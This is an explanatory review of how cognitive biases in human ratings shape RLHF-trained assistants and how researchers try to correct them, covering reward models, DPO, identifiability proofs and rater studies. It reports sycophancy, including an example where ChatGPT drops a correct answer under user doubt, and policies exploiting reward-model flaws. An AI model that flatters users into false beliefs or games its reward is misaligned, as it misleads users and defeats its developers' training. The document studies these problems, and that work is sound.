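# Correcting human feedback for cognitive biases before it trains an AI assistant

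## How human ratings train an assistant and where biases enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Companies use it to turn a language model, which has learned from a large amount of text how to continue any passage, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Human raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters pick. Developers also train on judgements from other AI models and on tasks where a program can check the result, such as code that must pass a test. Human ratings matter most where no such check exists, as with advice, explanation or a reply to somebody who is upset.

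Raters make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are biased in the same direction across raters. Many people favour longer answers, or answers that agree with them. A model trained on their choices learns these biases too. Researchers have proposed several ways to correct the ratings, or what the model learns from them, and have begun to test how well these methods work.

### From two answers to a trained assistant

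The method started with simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which they preferred. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a goal that is hard to write down in code. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked its outputs on about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted it to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and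 the researchers themselves.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's process for collecting ratings, in which a rater chats with the model about any task that can be done in text. At each turn, the rater sees two candidate replies and chooses the more helpful and honest one. The researchers mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" meant. At one stage, roughly twenty people had produced about 80% of the data, so their habits had a large influence on the ratings.

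The next step turns choices into numbers. A reward model is a second network that gives each answer a score, r. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(r(a) − r(b)))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. With β = 1, equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. In chess, the gap in Elo points between two players similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

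The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow the scores. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call it a coefficient for how rational the human is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that a rater with β at zero chooses between the two options at random, and that as β goes to infinity the rater always takes the better one. Bai and colleagues' version of the formula omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1 for every rater and every comparison. They found that a reward model fitted to helpfulness comparisons gave very accurate probabilities for the raters' choices. Developers want that accuracy, but such a model also predicts the raters' mistakes well.

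In the last step the assistant itself, known as the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards high scores. Pushed too far, the policy starts to exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training:

maximise: average reward − (1/s) × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

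KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The optimisation strength is s. A larger s means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation for high scores. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by e^(s·r), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer with a higher score therefore becomes more common by a calculable factor.

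Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran that ideal solution backwards: if the scores determine the policy's probabilities, then the probabilities reveal the scores. An answer's score equals 1/s times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses nothing but the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. A developer can then fit the policy straight to the raters' choices, making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Any bias in the choices goes into the assistant directly, with no separate reward model in between to inspect. (DPO papers usually write β for 1/s, which is a different quantity from the rationality parameter.)

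### What a wrong rating can be

A rater who picks the worse of two answers may have pressed the wrong button or lost attention for a moment. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such slips by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice.

Raters may also prefer a bad answer because they don't realize it is wrong. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful", but the raters still often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The researchers had not expected raters to check facts much. More time or a search tool might have prevented these mistakes.

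Raters can keep disagreeing even when none of them has made an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. If raters interpret the word differently, the developer should ask a clearer question, but if they value different things, an average of their ratings may suit nobody.

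A cognitive bias is a habit of judgement that pushes people in a predictable direction, away from what they would endorse on reflection. The textbook case is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the opening example. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and that she studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

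Length sways raters in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is tired, or who cannot judge the content, may fall back on the rule that longer is better. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) looked at MultiPref, a public collection of judgements from 227 raters. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer answer won about 73% of the time. Some of those longer answers were surely better, so not all of that lead is bias.

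These categories overlap. Raters who cannot check a fact may all accept the same fluent but false answer, and their ignorance then pushes ratings in one direction, as a bias does. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that on unfamiliar or value-laden questions some raters hold no opinion, while others make one up on the spot. A correction is meant to restore the judgement a rater would have given without the bias, but for these raters there may be no such judgement. Horter and colleagues assume that there is one. Agreement rates do not separate the categories either. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and that figure does not show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from taste.

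### Why more raters do not cure a shared bias

How much rater errors affect training depends heavily on whether they cancel out. If unbiased raters compare two equally good answers, one long and one short, their slips and guesses are as likely to favor one as the other. The votes of a hundred raters will typically be about five percentage points away from an even split, and those of ten thousand about half a point. The reward model then gives the two answers nearly equal scores, as it should.

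Suppose every rater has the same liking for length, worth 0.85 in log-odds. Log-odds are the quantity inside σ, so the bias adds to the difference in scores. If two answers are equally good, each rater picks the longer one with probability σ(0.85), or about 70%. Collecting ten thousand ratings instead of a hundred brings the split closer to exactly 70:30, which makes the developer more confident of a wrong number. The reward model fits the votes by scoring the long answer 0.85 higher, which is about 148 Elo points by Bai and colleagues' conversion. A short answer that is better by 0.5 still loses, 41 to 59. Random errors barely reduce the effect. If one choice in ten is random, the long answer's share falls from 70% to 68%.

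Majority voting strengthens the bias toward long answers. Reward models often learn from the majority label, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, and with panels of five raters the long answer wins the majority about 84% of the time. Training the policy then multiplies the odds of a long answer over a short one by e^(0.85s). At s = 2, an assistant that previously wrote long and short answers equally often would, in the ideal solution, write the long one about 85% of the time.

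Changing β does not correct the scores if every comparison uses the same β. When two scores are equal, the formula gives one half whatever β is, so fitting a 70:30 vote requires unequal scores. Horter and colleagues object to a fixed β because it treats every departure from the scores as uniform noise. However, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noisy-choice model with a fitted β can approximate many known systematic biases, and that setting β too high is particularly harmful. Treating a biased rater as unreliable is therefore a better approximation than treating them as dependable, but it would still give the longer of the two equal answers above a higher score.

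### Where a correction can act

A developer can step in at five points, from the first question put to a rater to the last score.

1. Collection. Clearer questions, more time and tools for checking facts all act before any bias reaches the data, and so does permission to abstain. Christiano and colleagues let raters declare two clips incomparable and left those pairs out.
2. Filtering, which means dropping suspect judgements. Bai and colleagues threw away every comparison in which the rater had expressed only the weakest available preference. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude ratings from people who contradict themselves when the same question comes round again.
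3. Reweighting. Bai and colleagues counted all the comparisons they kept equally. Horter and colleagues instead ask a judge model, a language model that assesses the rater's choice, how likely it is that bias shaped that choice. They then lower β for that one comparison so that it pulls less on the scores.
4. An explicit bias term. Ferrara and colleagues write the chance of preferring a to b as σ(r(a) − r(b) + θ(δ(a) − δ(b))), where δ is 1 if an answer has some declared attribute, such as being long, and 0 if it does not. The number θ is the rater's liking for that attribute.
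5. The finished reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, leave the ratings alone and subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with the user. They make it just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs.

The main difficulty is that votes alone cannot separate a bias toward length from a real difference in quality. In the example, a bias term of θ = 0.85 explains the whole 70:30 vote and leaves the two answers with equal scores, but the vote fits equally well if θ = 0 and the long answer really is 0.85 better. An assistant trained on the first reading would keep its answers about as long as before, while one trained on the second would grow wordier. A developer who removes the 0.85 has decided, on grounds other than those votes, that length does not make an answer better. Filtering and reweighting require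 the same decision, though less visibly, because a person or a judge model has to pick out the suspect judgements.

### Agreement with users who are wrong

Raters' preference for agreement is more dangerous than their preference for wordy answers, because a wordy answer may still be true. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found signs of this preference for agreement in 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. Other things being equal, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, so the two preferences conflict when the user is mistaken.

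Sycophancy is endorsing a user's stated or implied view even though it is false or unsound, a definition close to that of Shapira and colleagues. An assistant is sycophantic if it confirms a user's mistaken calculation, or accepts a false premise in order to answer the question built on it. If it would have made the same mistake without any hint from the user, it is ignorant rather than sycophantic. In one exchange printed by Sharma and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user doubted this without giving a reason, ChatGPT apologised and changed its answer to India.

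Other definitions of sycophancy are broader. Sharma and colleagues include any unwanted seeking of human approval. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) includes cases where affirming the user displaces independent judgement or a needed correction, even without a factual error. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement are not sycophantic by themselves.

The ratings most relevant to sycophancy come from mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If raters lean towards the endorsement, the reward model can learn to score it higher, and harder training can then make it more common. Biased ratings may not be the only cause. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deferring to a user's false belief is an excess of something useful, revising answers in light of the conversation. They found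 that the deference persisted even when no user's approval was at stake. If they are right, cleaner ratings might remove only part of the problem, and a crude penalty on agreement could make an assistant worse at accepting valid corrections.

Correcting the ratings raises two questions. Can a developer separate a rater's bias from their preference when the rater's choice reflects both? If so, does removing the bias make the assistant less sycophantic?

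## Proofs and simulations: what choices reveal about preferences

Before companies trained chat assistants on ratings, researchers were trying to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. They worked in inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what reward someone is pursuing from how they act. For example, a robot might watch a person drive and infer how much that person values speed. Most methods assumed that people act almost optimally, apart from random slips. The same assumption underlies reward models, because the Bradley–Terry model treats every choice as a noisy report of a score.

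Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption and found that an observer could then learn almost nothing about people's preferences from their behaviour. No amount of behaviour is enough unless the observer starts with some belief about what people want or what mistakes they make.

### A reward and a planner

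Their model splits a person into two parts. The reward function R assigns a number to every action in every situation. The planner p turns that reward into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The result, p(R) = π, is what the person does in every possible situation. The observer sees π and wants to work out R.

To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. More observation therefore cannot help. Even so, every reward R is compatible with every behaviour, because for any π there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an observer does based on a guess about R, some compatible reward makes the loss at least half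 the worst possible loss.

Other ambiguities are milder. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which action is best, and some ambiguities go away when the observer sees the same person in different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews proofs that two sufficiently different environments determine the rewards up to a constant, and that watching experts who plan over different horizons also reveals how much they discount the future. These proofs assume that the observer already knows the general rule by which people turn rewards into actions. Without that knowledge, the observer can mistake habits for preferences. In the review's example, each action's reward is set equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, which fits any behaviour perfectly but counts every habit as a preference.

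### Five readings of one rater

Suppose a rater picks the agreeable answer in every mixed pair. The natural explanation is that the rater wants accurate answers but gives in to a liking for agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions give four other explanations that predict the same choices.

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | What a developer would then build |
|---|---|---|
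| Accurate answers | Tries to pick them, but agreement outweighs accuracy | An assistant that corrects the user |
| Nothing | Picks the agreeable answer by reflex | Any assistant, since none is better than another |
| The agreeable answer, every time | Flawlessly | An assistant that always agrees |
| Anything but the agreeable answer | Always takes the option they like least | An assistant that always contradicts |
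| Inaccurate answers | Works against that wish, with the same weakness for agreement | An assistant that misinforms |

The three middle rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. In the "nothing" row, the reward is zero everywhere, so the planner alone determines the choices. In the "flawlessly" row, the reward determines them, because it gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to everything else, and the planner simply picks the option with the highest reward. Negating both this reward and this planner produces the contradicting assistant. The last row does the same to the natural reading, reversing both what the rater wants and how the rater pursues it. The two reversals cancel, so the choices stay the same.

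An ordinary reward model is closest to the "flawlessly" row, since it scores agreeable answers higher and treats any remaining inconsistency as chance. Some raters may have no preference for a bias to distort, in which case the "nothing" row would be right about them, absurd as it sounds. Asking the rater about new topics would not rule out any of the readings, because each one already covers every topic.

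### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this habit fails as a way to infer preferences from choices. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object.

If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces that behaviour. A program that specifies the pair therefore needs only a small addition to produce the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A program can build the degenerate pairs from the behaviour with a few extra instructions, such as "reward exactly this", so they are among the simplest explanations available. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few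 extra instructions, so the sign-flipped pair is about as simple as the original.

The results so far are proven, but Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reading a sensible person would endorse is considerably *more* complicated. They argue that a full account of someone's biases has to include how strong each one is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner has to include that difference. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

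A weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the right reading is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which basic operations like negation are short. That seems fair, although nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can also differ in length by enough to matter. Under the usual conversion from program length to probability, each extra bit halves the odds, so ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. A language in which "pick the largest" is shorter than "pick the smallest" could favour the accuracy-loving rater over the accuracy-hating one by that much. But this advantage would come from the language and would hold whatever the rater actually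 wanted.

The conjecture could be false. If the brain contains something like values and something like planning machinery, the shortest description of a person's behaviour might include both. The natural reading would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would no longer favour the wrong answer but still would not identify the right one.

A more general worry is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws plus starting conditions, and somebody could propose a "law" that produces the observed history from any starting conditions. Nobody gives up on physics for this reason. However, physicists can test a law in an experiment with new starting conditions. The equivalent test for raters would be to give them a known goal and see whether the same biases appear. Some of the simulations described below do this, and it requires information beyond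 the original choices.

Other measures of simplicity do not obviously make the idea work. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains when a program's running time is counted. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but another degenerate pair could meet that requirement by using a reflex in half of all situations and a reward built to fit the agent's actions in the other half.

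### What has to come from outside the choices

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing information a normative assumption. This is a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that cannot come from observation alone. They argue that people must share many such beliefs, because they constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

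The assumption that people mostly choose what they want is too weak. It rules out raters who work against themselves, but under it, the best explanation of the votes is that raters want agreement and never err in choosing it. To reach the natural reading, a developer has to assume something more specific, perhaps that accuracy matters more than agreement when somebody asks a factual question, or that raters choose better after checking the facts. I expect most raters would accept both assumptions if asked, but a developer who relies on them is using knowledge about people that is not in the votes.

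Every correction in the previous section relies on an assumption of this kind. Ferrara and colleagues state theirs openly by declaring length an attribute, while Horter and colleagues leave theirs to a judge model, which makes it harder to inspect.

Observing how a person reasons can help identify a motive that their choice leaves ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens, an unlikely hand, would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same move. Her reasoning would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, which would be strong evidence of her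 motive.

But someone still has to establish that a given process in her brain *is* an estimate of the cards. Steven Byrnes raised this difficulty in a comment on a later forum post by Armstrong, asking whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

### A biased user in another environment

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, however strange. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can remain even when the possible biases are few and realistic.

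They study a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. A user faces several slot machines with unknown success rates and plays one each round. The user follows Thompson sampling, which means keeping a range of plausible success rates for each machine, drawing one value at random from each range, and playing the machine with the highest draw. The user therefore plays promising machines more often but still tries uncertain ones.

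A user with a fixed bias misreads results. A success registers as a success with probability u, and a failure registers as a success with probability v. A machine with true success rate μ then appears to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose two machines succeed 80% and 40% of the time, with u = 0.9 and v = 0.3. To a biased user, the better machine appears to succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78, and the worse one with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54. An unbiased user whose machines actually succeed 78% and 54% of the time sees results with the same probabilities. If both users start with the same beliefs, they update and choose in the same way in every round, which can be proved by induction on the number of rounds. An observer who sees only which machine each user plays therefore can't do better than chance at identifying the biased user, however long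 the record.

In this example, the bias shrinks the gap between the machines from 40 percentage points to 24 but doesn't change their order. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, it reverses the order. The better machine appears to succeed 40% of the time and the worse one 60%, so the user comes to favour the worse machine. The user's choices then look exactly like those of a sensible person in a setting where that machine is better.

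Biechy and colleagues simulated six such configurations, including one that reverses the order, with 20,000 runs each. A trained classifier reached between 49.5% and 50.3% accuracy. The theorem already guarantees this result, so the simulations only check the mathematics.

The theorem depends on the observer not knowing the true success rates. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the machines' real results could tell the two users apart. For ratings, the closest equivalent is knowing which answer is correct, which is easier for factual questions than for advice.

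### Forcing failures to expose a bias

Unlike a fixed misreading, confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' version, users always read successes correctly, but the more they trust a machine, the more likely they are to read its failures as successes. In a simulation with four machines, this bias left 1,824 of 4,000 users stuck on a machine they had initially favoured, which succeeded half the time, even though another succeeded 80% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones through poor choices.

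The same stubbornness makes biased users identifiable. If the observer makes the favourite machine fail every time, an unbiased user soon gives up on it, whereas a user with strong confirmation bias keeps playing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced failures can distinguish the two as reliably as the observer likes, provided the user is confident enough at the start. In simulation, 95% accuracy took 16 rounds when the observer also dictated which machine to play, and 27 when users chose freely. The proof guaranteed success only by round 260.

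This test can fail completely for a fixed bias. If v = 0, so that failures always register as failures, a forced failure looks the same to the biased user and to the unbiased user in the altered environment, so they keep behaving identically under any schedule of forced failures.

In the example above, where v was 0.3, an intervention does reveal a difference: the biased user reads three in ten forced failures as successes, and the unbiased user reads none as successes. But the difference may be hard to exploit. After many forced failures on the better machine, the biased user's estimate of it drifts towards 0.3, still well below the other machine's 0.54, so both users end up switching and differ only in how quickly they do so. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify a fixed bias with v above zero. They also leave open whether passive watching might be enough to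 detect confirmation bias, since their impossibility proof covers only fixed bias.

They do not recommend trying the test on real people, because sixteen failures in a row would drive most users away and they want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. Finding a bias does not correct it. The test also works less well when the bias is weaker. At the mildest setting they report, the free-choice version had not reached 95% accuracy after 600 rounds.

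### From slot machines to pairs of answers

A person who uses an assistant every day is somewhat like the bandit player. They try its advice, see how things turn out and decide whether to rely on it again. If they mistake bad outcomes for good ones, their continued use looks like satisfaction.

Raters, by contrast, usually compare two answers, move on and never learn which advice would have worked. The theorem about forced failures does not apply directly to ratings, because the observer has no outcome to turn into a failure. The proofs also depend on Thompson sampling, but raters do not choose that way. Biechy and colleagues list habits, changing goals and gradual shifts in bias among the things their model leaves out.

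I think the basic confusion carries over. A rater who overestimates the quality of agreeable answers votes as an unbiased rater would if those answers really were better. The previous section described the same ambiguity with length.

A developer can also intervene when collecting feedback, by planting an error in the more agreeable answer and seeing whether the rater still prefers it. Unlike the observer of the slot machines, the developer then knows which choice is wrong. But the test reveals a bias only if raters want correct answers, which is the normative assumption again.

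Using a language model to detect biased users does not avoid the problem. Biechy and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, records of users' choices and asked which users were biased, and it did no better than chance. When they had it play a user whose history gave it a high expectation of success, it reported up to 35% of failures as successes, so a judge model may have its own confirmation bias.

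### Raters who differ in ways nobody recorded

The results so far concern one person, but a reward model learns from many, usually without data on who gave which rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. It can include a rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions, as well as a bias that comes and goes.

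Their example is an assistant that advises high-school students on applying to college and has to either mention or leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students giving feedback have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, so its value to each of them is −1, while its value to each of the other 20% is 10. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the assistant should mention it. But 80% of the students vote against mentioning it, and a reward model fitted to their votes scores the answer with the grant about 1.4 points lower than the answer without it.

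Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If raters compare randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others. This rule, which voting theorists call the Borda count, depends much more on how many raters prefer an answer than on how strongly they prefer it. The ranking does match average benefit when the hidden influences act like random noise that is equally strong for every answer. That condition fails if only tired raters favor length, because their preference affects long answers but not short ones. No method that uses only comparisons can recover average benefit in every case.

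Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that raters may be judging by different standards. They tested this on Anthropic's ratings, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of prompts designed to trick an assistant. Using a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

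The method detects disagreement among raters, so it is poorly suited to detecting a bias they share. If every rater likes long answers equally, their votes agree and the predicted range stays narrow. Comparing raters has a similar limit, because votes determine the raters' biases only up to a constant that they all share.

### When the observer knows the bias, or thinks so

The impossibility results apply to an observer who assumes nothing about how people err. Researchers at Berkeley asked how well an observer can infer people's preferences with a good or a poor assumption about their errors. They mostly used simulated people, whose true reward the experimenter knows.

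Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion or too much confidence that they could control chance events. The simulated people acted in small random worlds with ten situations and two possible actions, and an observer had to work out which of 64 possible rewards they were pursuing. When the observer knew the bias exactly, biased behaviour often revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. Every bias tested except loss aversion had this effect at some strength.

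A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars in much the same way, whatever speed they prefer. A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merges. An observer can therefore learn more about the preference from the short-sighted driver. Chan and colleagues measured the observer's remaining uncertainty on a scale where 1.39 means knowing nothing. The observer scored 1.38 after watching the far-sighted driver and 0.69 after watching the short-sighted one.

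Reward models already benefit from one kind of rater error. If raters never made mistakes, they would all choose the better answer, whether it was slightly or far better. Because they sometimes choose the worse one, the size of the majority shows how far apart the two answers are.

The benefit depends on how well the bias is modelled. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed that systematically biased people made only random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. But a rough model of the bias often helped a good deal. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed random errors, and so did an observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

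In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one more encouraging result about how errors in a model of human behaviour affect the reward inferred from it. The discouraging result concerns tasks where actions vary continuously, like steering. For any set of observations and any model of human behaviour, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half its maximum possible value. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by changing the model's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer recorded, a pattern of error that real people have no reason to follow.

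The good news requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, people must move towards it steadily and never turn back: somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. If the condition holds with strength c, then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the real person and the model

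Under this condition, a more accurate model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the inferred reward. The condition does not always hold, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it. In their experiments, the error still shrank as the observer's model came closer to actual behavior, first with simulated biases and then with ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The experimenters knew the players' true goal because they had placed the landing pad themselves.

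A guarantee of this sort can hold even when the error is large enough to matter. The raters in the previous section, comparing two equally good answers, favour the longer one by 0.85 points. A reward model that doesn't account for this bias predicts a 50:50 vote, but the actual vote is 70:30. This is a modest error in the model of the raters, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. If scores can differ by at most one point in either direction, c is about 0.2 for the reward model, and the bound allows an error of about 0.9 points. The actual error of 0.85 points is just within the bound, but it is large enough to make an assistant wordy.

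Both groups set aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Chan and colleagues gave the observer a model of the bias, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the right model would identify the reward.

### Learning the bias from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to train a neural network to learn the planner from behaviour. They accepted that this is impossible without assumptions and looked for weak ones. All versions of their method assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One version also assumed that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks, and another assumed instead that the person is close to rational. The reward could depend on where a person was but not on which move they made, which ruled out the explanation that people want to make the moves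 they make.

The tasks were mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Twelve simulated people walked through them: a rational one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of those six. The researchers then planned a route using the inferred reward and measured how much of the best possible true reward it earned. Averaged over the twelve, the routes earned 67% when the researchers assumed perfect rationality and 80% when they assumed noisy rationality. With the network that had learned from known rewards, the routes earned nearly 90%, though the network needed known rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. With a network that learned without known rewards, they earned about 85% if it started as a near-rational planner and close to zero otherwise.

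Shah and colleagues were nevertheless lukewarm about their method, because a neural network plans imprecisely. When the person observed was rational, an exact planning formula earned 98%, against about 87% for the learned planners. That comparison favours the formula, which correctly assumed that the person was rational. When the person's choices included random noise, the formula earned under 9%, and it averaged 72% over all twelve people. In this experiment, learning the bias was safer than assuming rationality, but less precise when that assumption was right.

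Later work still relies on assumptions, though different ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people whose errors fade as they learn a task. They prove that an observer can recover the reward in some settings and that no such guarantee is possible in others. Raters' liking for agreeable answers may not fade, especially if they never find out which answers were wrong.

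*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known, then training a model to infer reward directly from behaviour. It cites an earlier driving study that estimated people's skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable. That normative assumption is uncontroversial, and it was enough to distinguish clumsiness from intent.

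For ratings, the natural equivalent is a set of mixed pairs about facts that the developer can check. If raters choose the agreeable falsehood in 30% of them, the developer has a measure of the bias that does not come from the votes alone. The developer can use that figure to correct ratings of advice, where nobody can check the answer, only if raters err in the same way on advice as on facts. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption strong, because people may use different rules of thumb in different domains.

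## Studies of human raters: unstable answers and the effect of filtering

Developers usually collect a single judgement for each comparison, so they do not know whether the rater would make the same choice a week later. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same policy question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that they had no real opinion. Later researchers suggested that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ratings of AI output and worked out what would change if a developer removed the least consistent raters.

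### The same rater, asked twice

The researchers used two public datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with AI models and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. Raters in other datasets seldom judge the same thing twice, but in these two the same person often scored several similar prompts. The researchers used a small language model to measure the similarity between prompts, with 1 meaning identical. They kept PRISM pairs above 0.9 and PluriHarms pairs above 0.7. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the usual shift.

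By that rule, raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%). In a check on a much larger set of PRISM pairs, the rate was about 55%.

These figures overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. The two prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65. In the other 70, the rater may have given different scores because one answer was better. The 55% figure probably has the same problem, since it hardly changed when the researchers tightened the cut-off from loosely similar prompts to identical ones.

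In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts should get different scores. One prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. On average, raters scored the second prompt 23 points higher, which seems sensible. On a stricter count, Ghafouri and colleagues found 78 clear inconsistencies among the 673 (12%). In 47 of them, a rater gave scores more than 30 points apart to prompts that made the same request. In the other 31, a rater scored the milder prompt as clearly more harmful.

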